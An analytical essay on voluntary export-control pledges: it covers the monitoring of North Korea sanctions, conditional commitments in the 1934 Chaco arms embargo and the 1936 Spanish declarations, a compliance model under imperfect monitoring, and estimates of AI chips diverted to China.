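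India's sales of sensitive electronics to Russia fell suddenly in 2024 after the United States reportedly warned Indian banks, a rare sign of how strongly banks can react. But that warning came from a government that can cut a bank off from the dollar. An observer's report can have a similar effect only if banks expect such a government to read it.

Ship registers tend to wait for an official decision. *Comoros Islands removes sanctioned N. Korean ship from its registry* (NK News) reports that Comoros struck the *Petrel 8* from its register after the UN had sanctioned the ship. Delays at the UN's 1718 Committee can therefore delay deregistration. Governments nominated seven ships for UN sanctions in December 2025, and the Committee had still not acted the following May, when ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service complained in the *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability*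 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They published the ships' names and registration numbers, so an insurer or a port could act without waiting for the Committee.

### When other governments stop cooperating

Signatories can also respond to a finding by withholding something from the offender, such as information, licences or membership. For example, China applied to join three voluntary export-control groups, including Wassenaar, in the 2000s, but the applications stalled because members were worried about what it was selling. According to SIPRI, China's interest in joining then declined. The members kept out an exporter they distrusted, but this also left it outside the groups' rules.

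Retaliation between governments can also hurt bystanders such as relief organisations. Kleine-Ahlbrandt says that the United States held up the aid exemptions to retaliate against Russia and China for delaying additions to the sanctions list. An observer can also lose governments' cooperation. The former coordinator writes that governments gave the panel less and less intelligence in its last years because the Russian and Chinese experts objected when the panel used the best of it.

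### How much difference naming makes

Arnold, an insider, believes countries often had an interest in staying out of the panel's reports. Counting what happened after each report would be a poor test of that judgement.

Comparing a government's conduct before and after a report can give a misleading picture of the observer's influence. According to Greig, North Korean technology workers were having trouble entering China by July 2025 because Chinese officials had become alarmed about spying. MSMT's report on those workers came out three months later, so a comparison that ignored the cause could credit MSMT with a change China made for its own reasons. If a government instead acts on a private warning, it has already changed by the time the report appears, and the same comparison would give the observer too little credit.

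The published successes are also selective, because MSMT only offers to highlight countries that act. Greig names four countries that had taken meaningful steps by July 2026, of the roughly 40 the scheme reached. China is a discouraging case. All North Korean workers should have left by the end of 2019. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025, but MSMT estimates that about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

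A fairer test could use ships, because outsiders can track them. Suppose an observer has confirmed evidence against 40 ships, names 20 of them immediately, chosen at random, and withholds the other 20 names for three months. Suppose foreign ports then admit 15 of the unnamed ships (75 per cent) but only 9 of the named ones (45 per cent) during those months. With so few ships, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if naming had no effect, so the observer would need to repeat the test. It would also have to let 20 suspect ships sail for three months without warning anyone.

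The panel's end is the worst result recorded here. MSMT argues that Russia closed the panel to escape scrutiny of its arms purchases. MSMT's members are Russia's opponents, but the timing is consistent with their claim, and Russia had for 14 years supported renewing the panel's mandate.

### Suppressed findings, partisan monitors and clean reports

Anyone whose approval a report needs can also demand cuts. In August 2018 Russia blocked the panel's midterm report. Diplomats said anonymously that the panel then removed several paragraphs on Russian oil trade at Moscow's urging, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Russia denied applying pressure. The United States blocked the amended version over what it saw as Russian interference, according to Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018). The report never came out, according to NK News' *How Cold War squabbling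 hinders North Korea sanctions*.

Most suppression was less visible. The panel published only what all its experts accepted, so a single expert could keep an investigation out of a report. Kleine-Ahlbrandt recalls moving some of the excluded material into the annexes. Members of another UN panel told the Center on Global Energy Policy that after their first report was blocked in 2011, they had to balance their reports very carefully if they wanted anyone to see them.

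The consensus rule helped when Russia called the panel biased, because Arnold could reply that the Russian and Chinese experts had agreed to every report. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, found that Council members had broadly accepted the panel's work as a baseline for discussion.

Russia and China can't edit MSMT's reports, but they can easily dismiss them. North Korea called MSMT a "plot-breeding organization" in September 2026. Kleine-Ahlbrandt had predicted that any body outside the UN would lack credibility and influence, whereas the former coordinator expected accurate reporting to earn trust fairly quickly. Neither prediction has been proved right so far. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some Council members still appear to doubt MSMT's authority, but Argentina, Pakistan and Laos took its findings seriously enough to act or reply.

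A clean report can do more harm than a disputed one. British ministers used the observers' count of zero to defend the Spanish scheme, and the amended 2018 report, if published, would have made Russia's oil trade look cleaner than the panel believed it was. MSMT's reports pose a milder risk of this kind because each covers one subject, so a country missing from the report on workers may still be shipping parts.

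### Rules for an independent report

A pledge's founders can prevent some of this by fixing the publication date in advance and giving no signatory a vote on the text. A government that objects could add a signed reply, much as the Chinese expert on the panel added dissenting footnotes in 2021. MSMT has no fixed schedule. Five months passed between its first two reports and almost eleven before the third, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay means trouble.

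The observer's staff should answer to the observer rather than to their governments. The panel's independence weakened after the United States tried, near the end of Kleine-Ahlbrandt's term, to install someone who had represented it on the 1718 Committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who reported to its foreign ministry, and other countries followed. The former coordinator would recruit trained investigators of any nationality and have them step aside from cases involving their own countries.

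Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) offer some support for neutral staff in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. These figures show only what governments chose, not how well it worked, but they also argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Because governments have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron, they suggest triggers that work without an accuser. For a pledge on goods, a similar rule might require the observer to publish any trade gap above a set size that a signatory leaves unexplained for 60 days.

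Each report should also state what the observer could not see, which ports and routes it left out, and which governments did not answer. This work is expensive. Russia and China cut the panel's budget and restricted its travel, according to Arnold, so signatories would do better to pay several years in advance. The former coordinator also includes legal costs, because companies that hesitated to sue a UN panel may be more willing to sue a small office outside the UN.

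## Commitments that depend on what others do

A report can embarrass a government into stopping a sale, but a government that expects a competitor to make the sale instead may decide that stopping is pointless. Governments with that worry often make conditional commitments, which are promises that take effect, or stay in effect, only if named others act in the same way.

The simplest conditional commitment is "if these states join", where a government lists the exporters it competes with and waits for all of them. Another is "if enough join", where the trigger is a number of governments or a share of the trade. The Arms Trade Treaty worked this way and took effect only after 50 states had ratified it. A government can also stop its exports at once and promise not to resume them "while others comply". This condition determines how long the pledge lasts rather than when it starts, and only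 somebody who watches the shipments can tell whether it still holds.

### The fear of losing the sale

In June 1934, French diplomats at the League of Nations were discussing an arms embargo against Bolivia and Paraguay, which had been at war over the Chaco region since 1932. Italy had not agreed to take part. In *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, Gilbert, the US consul, reported that the French had told him an embargo without Italy would be useless and would "merely give Italy all the advantages in munitions sales".

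They complain that a country that abstains loses the sale without keeping the guns from the buyer. How true this is depends on whether other countries can supply the same item. If three others have the same rifle in stock, one refusal delays the buyer by a few weeks, but if nobody else makes the item, a single government can stop the trade.

Early in 1933 Britain stopped arms exports to both China and Japan on its own, then dropped the ban on 8 March because no other government had followed (Schüle, 1935, *Geschichte des Waffenembargos im Chacokonflikt*, a legal history of the Chaco embargo). Chile had also held up arms for a time at Arica, the Pacific port through which much of Bolivia's cargo passed, but by early 1933 it was letting them through. A Chilean official explained that Bolivians were so angry that some might come down the railway and seize a port. In a despatch to Washington,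 *The Ambassador in Chile (Culbertson) to the Secretary of State*, Culbertson called this far-fetched and suspected that Chile did not want "to bear alone the onus of an arms embargo".

Some British politicians thought their country should abstain whatever its rivals did. In July 1934 Lord Strabolgi, speaking for the Labour opposition, told the House of Lords, "let other people reap the harvest of death if they wish". Lord Cecil, who had helped found the League, pointed to the slave trade, which Britain had given up before its competitors. Britain suffered a real loss by doing so, but Cecil thought it had more than recovered. Neither argument depends on the embargo shortening the war, so the prospect of Italy taking the orders doesn't refute either of them.

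Lord Stanhope, the foreign affairs under-secretary, said that Bolivia was threatening an extra war tax on British companies if Britain kept refusing it arms. According to Hansard (1934), he thought it futile to expose those companies to harm for an embargo that was not ending the war.

### Working out who can join

When several governments attach conditions to a promise, it is not obvious who will end up bound by it, because one government's refusal may release another, which releases a third. A simple procedure can identify the governments that remain bound.

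1. Assume that every invited government complies.
2. Strike out any government whose condition fails under that assumption.
3. Check the remaining governments again, because each removal may break somebody else's condition. Repeat until nobody drops out.

The governments that remain form the largest consistent group, meaning the largest group in which every member's condition holds if all members comply. No consistent group can be larger, because the procedure never strikes out a member of one. Conditions that hold when only the group complies also hold when more governments comply. This assumes that an extra member never puts anybody off. If one government would join only if its rival stayed out, the procedure could give the wrong answer.

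Suppose there are four exporters. A will stop selling whatever happens, B will stop if A does, C will stop if D does, and D will stop if C does. If all four comply, every condition holds, so the largest consistent group is all four.

If the group instead starts empty and governments join only when their conditions already hold, A stops selling and B follows. C and D each wait for the other, so the group never grows beyond two. The conditions are the same in both cases, and both outcomes are stable.

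To get from two members to four, either C and D have to stop selling at the same time, or one of them has to stop before its condition holds and risk losing sales if the other does not follow. A neutral official could collect all the conditions, run the procedure, and announce a date on which everyone in the largest group stops. Then nobody has to go first, but this works only if the conditions are final, and in the Chaco case they weren't.

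### The first attempt at a Chaco embargo

Bolivia and Paraguay made hardly any weapons, so an embargo on imports looked promising. Both are landlocked, so the arms also had to cross or pass a neighbour. In 1932 Argentina and Chile proposed that the bordering states refuse to let arms through, but nobody acted on the proposal, according to *The Arms Embargo Against Bolivia and Paraguay* (Fenwick, 1934). In May 1933 Paraguay formally declared war, telling the League that it wanted to prevent the transit of arms through neighbouring countries, according to *Chaco Dispute*.

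Britain and France asked the League's Council to consider a general embargo in February 1933. The next week Seán Lester, the Irish delegate working on the proposal, told Dublin that Bolivia and Paraguay would attend the Council's discussion and that their votes against would presumably deprive the decision of legal effect. The plan was to have every other member agree and then seek the cooperation of other states on the strength of a "moral decision" (Lester, 1933, *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*). The embargo was therefore a voluntary pledge. A legal committee of the League's Assembly confirmed this in September 1934, when it found that members who banned arms sales were exercising their own sovereignty and not applying any article of the Covenant.

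By 26 April 1933 twelve governments had accepted a draft declaration, according to Hansard (1933). They included Britain, France, Germany and Czechoslovakia, as well as Guatemala and Panama, which had few arms to sell. That November the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons that nothing had followed because seven members of the Council had made their acceptance depend on other countries such as the United States, where the president could not impose an embargo until Congress passed a law (Hansard).

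President Hoover had asked Congress for that power in January 1933. The bill failed over whether a president could punish only the aggressor or had to treat both sides alike. In May a State Department official told senators that the United States was ready to join other governments in an embargo on Bolivia and Paraguay as soon as the bill passed. The official also warned that, without the law, European governments could blame American inaction for their own failure to act in the Far East, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the Committee On Foreign Relations* (1933).

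Much the same happened over the Chaco. A year later Stanley Baldwin, answering for Simon in the Commons, explained that the Americans had been unable to act. When an MP asked whether their refusal had caused the failure, Baldwin replied, according to Hansard, "The House can draw its own conclusions."

A government that makes a conditional promise won't have to act on it if somebody else is sure not to meet the condition. The seven governments may all have been sincere, but nobody could tell which of them were while the United States could not act.

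### Italy's list and Japan's refusal

In May 1934 a League commission back from South America reported that both sides in the war were getting their arms from American and European countries. On 17 May Eden, then Lord Privy Seal, again proposed an embargo, and the League began asking governments whether they would join. President Roosevelt had meanwhile sent Congress a narrower bill that covered only this war and treated both sides alike. Congress passed it within days, and on 28 May Roosevelt approved it and banned arms sales to both countries.

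Fenwick, an American professor of international law, read this step as a challenge to other countries, since the United States had gone ahead with only an assurance that they would cooperate. The step had some effect. Germany's consul in Geneva told the American consul that Berlin would follow American policy, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, a chronological list of the diplomatic telegrams. The American step also removed the obstacle that had blocked the 1933 attempt.

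Italy had already given the League a list of states whose agreement it required, and in early June it added the Soviet Union and Japan, Gilbert reported. Cecil suspected that Italy had picked the two states least likely to agree. Italy also wanted its current contracts exempted. An MP had heard that these might run for about ten years, but Eden had no information about their length, according to Hansard.

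The Soviet Union accepted without conditions. Japan, which had announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League, declined to take part in any of the League's political action. It added that it had never exported arms to Bolivia or Paraguay.

By July several governments were waiting for each other. Stanhope described most of their conditions to the Lords on 12 July, and the others appear in Gilbert's telegrams and later parliamentary answers. The table applies the procedure to these conditions.

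| Government | What it required | Drops out in |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Refused to join | Round 1 |
| Italy | A list of states, including the Soviet Union and Japan | Round 2 |
| Belgium | Every invited state | Round 2 |
| Chile | Every consulted state, naming Japan | Round 2 |
| France | Italy | Round 3 |
| Britain | 21 named states, evidently including Italy | Round 3 |
| Peru | Whatever Chile did | Round 3 |
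| Uruguay | The agreement of "neighbouring countries" | Round 3 or not at all |

Uruguay's condition was met if it referred to Uruguay's own neighbours, Argentina and Brazil, which both joined. But if it meant the countries bordering the war, as the American minister in Montevideo seems to have understood, those included Chile, and Uruguay drops out as well.

On paper, Japan's refusal was enough to release Italy, Belgium and Chile from their commitments, and their departure released France, Britain and Peru. That left the United States, the Soviet Union and a number of smaller exporters. In practice, Stanhope counted five governments that were stopping arms: Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. Britain had acted before its own condition was met. It had issued no new licences since 9 May, although Eden refused to promise that it would continue "indefinitely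 and in all circumstances", according to Hansard's *Bolivia and Paraguay Arms Embargo*. The Soviet Union was free to act but was not yet on Stanhope's list. The procedure identifies governments that no longer have an unmet condition to justify delay, but some of them will still be slow.

The deadlock came from the wording of the conditions. Italy, Belgium and Chile required Japan to accept the embargo, and it would not. If they had required only that Japan ship no arms to the Chaco, the condition would have been met and no country in the table would have dropped out. They had some reason to want Japan's signature, because Japan might have started exporting once its competitors stopped. But a government can check shipments month by month and resume its own sales if another country starts exporting.

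The chairman of the League committee handling the embargo, the Mexican diplomat Francisco Castillo Nájera, proposed a joint undertaking to get the governments to act, but they weakened it until it bound them to very little. Italy objected even to putting the draft before the Council's members. Castillo Nájera believed that the Italians did not want to make their attitude so explicit, and that they had long-term contracts to deliver arms. The Italians privately said instead that they doubted other states would apply the embargo honestly. The embargo had no observer who might have settled that doubt.

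Britain pressed Italy through its ambassador in Rome, and MPs kept naming Italy as the obstacle. According to Hansard, one MP asked Simon on 4 July how long Italy would go on "holding up the whole world"; Simon told the Commons on 23 July that Italy would ban the exports after all, and two days later that it would make no exception for current contracts. The pressure and the publicity probably both helped. Britain's own condition was now met, and it formally accepted at once.

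With Italy's condition gone, the procedure removes only Japan, Belgium, Chile, Peru and perhaps Uruguay, while France and Britain stay in. Even so, governments took weeks to act. They had set conditions about which other states would join, but few had set any about when. In September the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, complained to the League's Council that the embargo was unfair to the states already applying it while others did not, and Eden supported him, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Arms Embargo* (1934).

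### The embargo in operation

Simon announced on 31 October that the embargo had "at last been put into operation". All the arms-making countries that had accepted it in principle reported that they had acted by the end of September, without exceptions for current contracts. An MP asked whether this meant no arms were now reaching either side. According to Hansard, Simon advised the MP to study the answer already given.

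The next day Eden gave the Commons a list of the governments that had formally put the embargo into operation, 28 by Hansard's count. Belgium was on it although Japan had still not joined, so Belgium had dropped its condition. Seven other governments had accepted the embargo but were not on the list: Austria, which already banned all arms exports under its own law; Guatemala, Mexico and Panama, which were willing but had not yet reported taking any measures; and Chile, Peru and Uruguay.

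Chile, Peru and Uruguay were not important arms makers, but arms could pass through them to the war between Bolivia and Paraguay. Chile and Peru border Bolivia and have Pacific ports, and ships could unload cargo for Paraguay at Montevideo, Uruguay's capital, to go on by river. In *The Chaco Embargo*, The Spectator welcomed the agreement but expected that arms might still get through "some contiguous country".

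The exporters had not all stopped the same things either. The United States let through goods that were finished and ready for delivery before 28 May, which seems to have mostly helped Bolivia. Paraguayan newspapers blamed this concession on the influence of the Standard Oil Company. According to Des Portes (1934), in *The Minister in Bolivia (Des Portes) to the Secretary of State*, Bolivia complained that Paraguay bought little from the United States and would go on getting supplies from Italy and Argentina. Britain allowed three shipments after 9 May under older licences.

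The embargo covered aeroplanes, engines and parts, according to Hansard (1935), but the French had understood that the American ban did not cover aeroplanes or engines. In July Britain refused to sell Paraguay two aeroplanes that the buyer described as "for purely ambulance purposes". Paraguay could also have used them for reconnaissance, and Britain could not have checked.

*Arms Embargo Broken* (The Press, 1934) reported that in December the British government gave the League details of munitions still reaching both sides. Schüle describes two complaints, dated 19 and 21 December, about Belgian munitions shipped to Arica and Montevideo and an export licence for munitions that Norway had issued. Conditions still left the governments of Chile and Uruguay, where the two ports were, uncommitted. Belgium and Norway had no such excuse, since both had put the embargo into operation.

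Chile replied that transit had nothing to do with the embargo. Schüle thinks this was not quite right, because the official who presented the proposal to the Council in May had described it as banning "les exportations ou le transit" (exports or transit). The League committee that received Britain's complaints took note of them, asked the countries concerned to comment and informed the other members, but nobody faced any consequences for the breach.

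It also seems that nobody tried to measure the trade through neighbouring countries. In February 1935 an MP, Geoffrey Mander, asked about South American governments that would not stop arms in transit as long as other governments failed to stop the exports. Simon was not sure that those governments had given this answer. According to Hansard, as far as he knew, the committee had not recommended asking them how much they were letting through. If Mander was right, the transit countries were waiting for the exporters to act, but the exporters' bans could not work properly until the transit countries acted.

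By then the common embargo was over. Bolivia had accepted the League's peace proposals and Paraguay had objected to several of them. On 16 January 1935 the committee asked governments to lift the ban for Bolivia and tighten it for Paraguay. By 11 March fourteen had done so or announced that they would. Eden thought it must be assumed that arms were going to Bolivia again, according to Hansard's *Bolivia Supply of Arms*. Paraguay had given notice on 23 February that it would leave the League, according to ibiblio. The fighting stopped in June, after a group of American governments mediated.

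Governments took nineteen months, from February 1933 to September 1934, to agree to stop sending arms to both Bolivia and Paraguay, and they kept the agreement for about three and a half months. They published no measure of whether the two armies received fewer arms. Hansard records that in March 1935 Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, had no useful statement to make about how well the ban on Paraguay alone was working.

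### The Spanish declarations of August 1936

Britain and France set better conditions when the Spanish Civil War began. In notes exchanged on 15 August 1936, each promised to ban exports, re-exports and transit of arms to Spain, even under existing contracts, once Germany, Italy, Portugal and the Soviet Union had made the same declaration. This wording dealt in advance with Chile's argument about transit and Italy's argument about contracts.

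It was also quick. Britain started its ban on 19 August without waiting, and by 24 August all the named governments had accepted.

But the condition was that these governments make a declaration. Germany and Italy met it in 1936 by sending their letters, and went on supplying Franco. In 1934 Japan had refused to sign, although it behaved as the other governments wanted. In both cases the governments that set the condition chose the wrong test, because whether a government signed did not show how it would behave.

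On 7 October the Soviet Union warned that it would consider itself free of its obligations if the violations did not stop at once. On 23 October, when its tanks had already begun arriving in Spain, it declared that it was bound no more than any other participant. Its promise had first depended on these states joining, and now in effect depended on others complying. The governments had no observers on the routes to Spain until the following April, so each side relied on its own intelligence and its own view of who had broken the agreement first.

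### The no-undercut rule

Members of some present-day supplier groups make commitments that apply to each refusal separately. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which covers nuclear goods, and the Australia Group, which covers materials and equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons, are both voluntary, and both have a form of no-undercut rule. A member that refuses a licence notifies the others. If the same buyer then asks another member for essentially the same item, that member promises to consult the government that refused before approving the sale.

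The member that refuses first therefore doesn't have to trust its competitors to turn the buyer away too, because it knows that they have seen the refusal and will tell it before they sell. Britain improvised part of this during the Chaco embargo by reporting its refusal of a sale to the League. An editorial in Papers Past's *Embargo on Arms Traffic* said that registering the refusal in this way should encourage other nations to act similarly.

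A no-undercut rule usually lets a member approve a sale that another member has refused, as long as it consults that member first. If the rule gave members a veto, a government could block a rival's contract by refusing a sale that its own exporters never expected to win. Consultation still makes undercutting awkward, because the approving government has to defend the sale to the government whose exporters lost the business. Wassenaar's members face less of this pressure because they only have to report an undercutting sale of sensitive goods afterwards.

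A no-undercut rule does not bind suppliers outside the group, and it may fail if the buyer returns under a new name or orders a slightly different model. Outside observers cannot easily check compliance because members normally keep their refusals and approvals confidential.

### When keeping the promise pays

Once a pledge is running, each signatory has to decide again and again whether to keep it. Whether it does depends partly on how good the monitoring is, and a simple model shows how. It uses five quantities:

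- g is the extra gain from breaking the pledge for one period, such as the profit on a forbidden sale.
- L is what the signatory loses in each period once cooperation has ended and everyone sells.
- d is patience, the weight that the signatory gives to a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. At d = 0.9, next year's 10 counts as 9 today.
- p is the chance that a breach is detected and ends cooperation.
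- q is the chance that a false alarm ends cooperation in a period when the signatory has complied.

Count each period after the collapse as worth 0, so that each period of cooperation is worth L. Let V be the total value of a working pledge to a signatory that keeps it. The signatory gets L now. With probability 1 − q the pledge survives into the next period, when it is worth V again, discounted by d:

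V = L + d(1 − q)V, and therefore V = L / (1 − d(1 − q))

If the signatory breaks the pledge once, it gets L + g now, but the pledge survives with probability only 1 − p. Its total is L + g + d(1 − p)V. Complying is at least as good when

L + d(1 − q)V ≥ L + g + d(1 − p)V

The L on each side cancels. Collecting the terms in V gives g ≤ d(p − q)V, and substituting the value of V gives

g ≤ d(p − q)L / (1 − d(1 − q))

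To tell whether a signatory would gain from breaking the pledge, it is enough to check single breaches. If any single breach would leave the signatory worse off, so would any series of breaches, because it would do better to leave out the last one, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. The same holds for an endless series, because far-off periods count for almost nothing.

With d = 0.9, L = 10 and p = 0.1, monitoring catches one breach in ten. If there are no false alarms, V is 100 and the limit on g is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. A signatory will pass up a forbidden sale worth nearly as much as a period of cooperation, even though it would probably not be caught, because it would lose so much future cooperation if it were.

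If q is 0.05, the limit falls to about 3.1. This is partly because p − q halves, since a signatory that complies now faces half the risk of collapse that a cheating one does. V also drops from 100 to 69, because even a signatory that always complies can expect the pledge to last only about 20 periods. If q rises to 0.1, the limit is zero. Cooperation is then as likely to end after a period of compliance as after a breach, so the monitoring gives nobody a reason to comply.

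In this formula, q measures how often a false alert leads governments to abandon the pledge, not the error rate for single shipments. Governments can lower q by asking for better evidence before abandoning it.

The model assumes that g, the gain from breaking the pledge, stays constant, though it probably grows as a pledge succeeds. When most sellers abstain, the buyer will pay more to any who don't. Russia, for example, has paid Chinese suppliers several times what their other customers pay. A pledge can also hold for years against small orders and then fail when a very large one arrives.

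L, the amount a member loses when cooperation ends, depends on who else is in the pledge. If an outsider supplies half of what the members withhold, cooperation achieves less and L is smaller. The largest temptation g that the pledge can withstand is proportional to L, so halving L halves it. This is the best argument for Italy's list, since a government has good reason to want the main suppliers in the pledge before it joins. But it does not explain why Italy named a country that had never sold arms to either side.

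Detection also has to have consequences. In December 1934 Britain found and reported munitions shipments that had reached both armies, but the other governments carried on as before. An exporter weighing another sale therefore faced almost no risk of consequences.

Finally, the other signatories have to be willing to start selling again. Most would be, since abstaining alone loses them sales and achieves little. A government that followed Cecil's advice and refused to sell no matter what others did would have good reasons for keeping its word, but its rivals could cheat without fear that it would retaliate.

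### Responses milder than collapse

The formula applies to a harsh rule, under which a single alarm from any signatory ends cooperation for good. The rule becomes much worse as a pledge grows. If ten signatories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm in a given period, the chance of at least one false alarm in that period is about 40 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on g falls from 3.1 to about 0.6.

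The governments could instead suspend the pledge for a fixed time and then resume it. Members of a price-fixing cartel face the same difficulty when sales drop, because they can't tell whether a member is cheating or the market is weak. Economists often model them as cutting prices for a while before returning to the agreed price. If we ignore the risk from having two signatories and use the original numbers (d = 0.9, L = 10, p = 0.1, q = 0.05), a four-period suspension gives a limit of about 1.3. This deters less than permanent collapse, but V rises from 69 to 87 because a false alarm now halts cooperation for four periods instead of permanently. If the largest gain on offer is 1, the short suspension is the better rule, because it still prevents cheating and loses less after a false alarm.

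Signatories can also check an alarm before they respond. Suppose a second, independent source confirms 80 per cent of real breaches and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. The chance of acting on a real breach, p, falls from 0.1 to 0.08, but the chance of acting on a false alarm, q, falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. The limit on g rises from 3.1 to about 6.8, even though the signatories act on fewer real breaches. Under a rule of permanent collapse, a slower and more careful observer can therefore deter more cheating than a quick one.

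A response can also match the size of the breach. The Soviet declaration of 23 October 1936 was roughly of this kind, since a government bound no more than the others may ship as much as they do. Matching avoids a total collapse over one consignment, but it is sensitive to counting errors. If each side overestimates the other's shipments by 20 per cent and matches the estimate, the trade grows by 20 per cent with every response and is about six times as large after ten. Answering with only four-fifths of the estimate would more than cancel the error, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96, and shipments would slowly shrink.

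## How AI chips travel and how many are diverted

A government that matches its response to a rival's shipments needs a rough count of them. The most detailed public estimate is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had reached China in violation of US export rules by the end of 2025. This unit counts chips by computing power, with one Nvidia H100 as 1. At the low end of the range, smuggling adds a small amount to China's legal purchases and its own production, while at the high end it has supplied most of the country's AI computing power.

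Like the controls on exports to Russia, these rules are binding law, but the researchers who do the counting have no power to enforce them. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful chips and has refused licences for China by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. The limits have changed several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under them, and sold it to China lawfully until April 2025, when the US government required a licence for it too. An H20 server could therefore be shipped to China legally without a licence in March but not in May. The government relented that July.

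### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the silicon for nearly all the leading AI chips. It also packages them, joining the processor to stacks of fast memory on a single base. The research group Epoch AI tracks how much of TSMC's output each chip designer uses. An observer at TSMC would see more AI chips than anywhere else but learn almost nothing about diversion, because the chips are still several sales away from a user.

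According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some chips then travel for testing, occasionally more than once. Vietnam has testing plants, so a crate of H100s there may be there legally.

Companies such as Gigabyte, Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo build the chips into servers, usually eight to a server, though the largest current systems are racks of 72 chips. Much of this work happens in Taiwan, and some in Mexico. Mexico's imports from Taiwan, led by servers, rose 146 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

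AI chips are expensive for their size. Lenovo sold 60 circuit boards, each designed for up to eight H100s, for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. That is $180,000 a board and at least $22,500 a chip. Complete servers cost more. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms packed for shipping, by the company's published figures, so two people with a pallet truck can move one, worth a few hundred thousand dollars.

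Customs services usually record a complete server under code 8471.50, which covers computer processing units of all kinds, and loose cards and boards under 8473.30, which covers computer parts. Trade figures for such broad categories can still reveal a new trade route. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1,874 million in March 2025, according to official Taiwanese data cited by Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, which explains at least part of the rise.

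Most servers go to a handful of well-known buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Servers are harder to trace among the other buyers, which include small cloud companies, distributors and resellers in dozens of countries. Nvidia screens some of these buyers by requiring server makers that want its systems in quantity to show that their customers have three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. This checks the buyer named on the order, but the server can be moved again after delivery.

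Gigabyte said in November 2026 that it had used serial numbers to trace a rack found in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia, which had received it as a sample in late 2025. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte said it had all the required permits and a signed agreement against diversion. Its records did not show what happened to the rack after delivery, so it had to ask the customer.

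Public indictments describe largely the same few methods. Someone gives the supplier a false end user, often a shell company in a third country, and sends the servers on after they arrive. In some cases, other machines are also substituted for the servers an inspector expects to see. In the Lenovo sale, the buyer named an American end user, but the boards were for a company in Shenzhen. Unusually, one courier handled the whole journey, from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports a larger case from October 2026, in which US prosecutors alleged a conspiracy to send China more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. One shipment, 27 servers for about $7.6 million, allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur first.

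### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been diverted to China. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI based these figures on a count of chips leaving lawful supply chains and a separate estimate of sales on the grey market inside China.

Twelve cases of alleged diversion, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up nearly 90 per cent of that total. In the first, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. The second concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's counts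 at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are mostly of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false, exaggerated or about chips that never reached China, and scaled up the remainder to account for undiscovered smuggling. It counted between half and all of the Supermicro servers as diverted, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips.

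In a rough calculation with middle values, three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the roughly 30,000 from the smaller cases add up to about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves roughly 153,000. It also assumes that the known cases are about 25 per cent of all diversion, which gives a total of about 610,000 (153,000 ÷ 0.25). The actual model repeatedly draws random values for each input and gets a median of 530,000.

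The estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end). In the rough version, 10 per cent gives a total of about 1.5 million and 80 per cent gives about 190,000, which covers nearly the whole range the model produces for this side, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on the rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, 33 per cent. It argues that detection is more likely for chips than for most contraband because one arrest also exposes a smuggler's earlier deliveries. But tax offices have a list of taxpayers to audit, and there is no similar list of shell companies that buy servers.

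The estimate also leans heavily on a single prosecution. Without the Supermicro case, the rough version falls from 610,000 to about 270,000.

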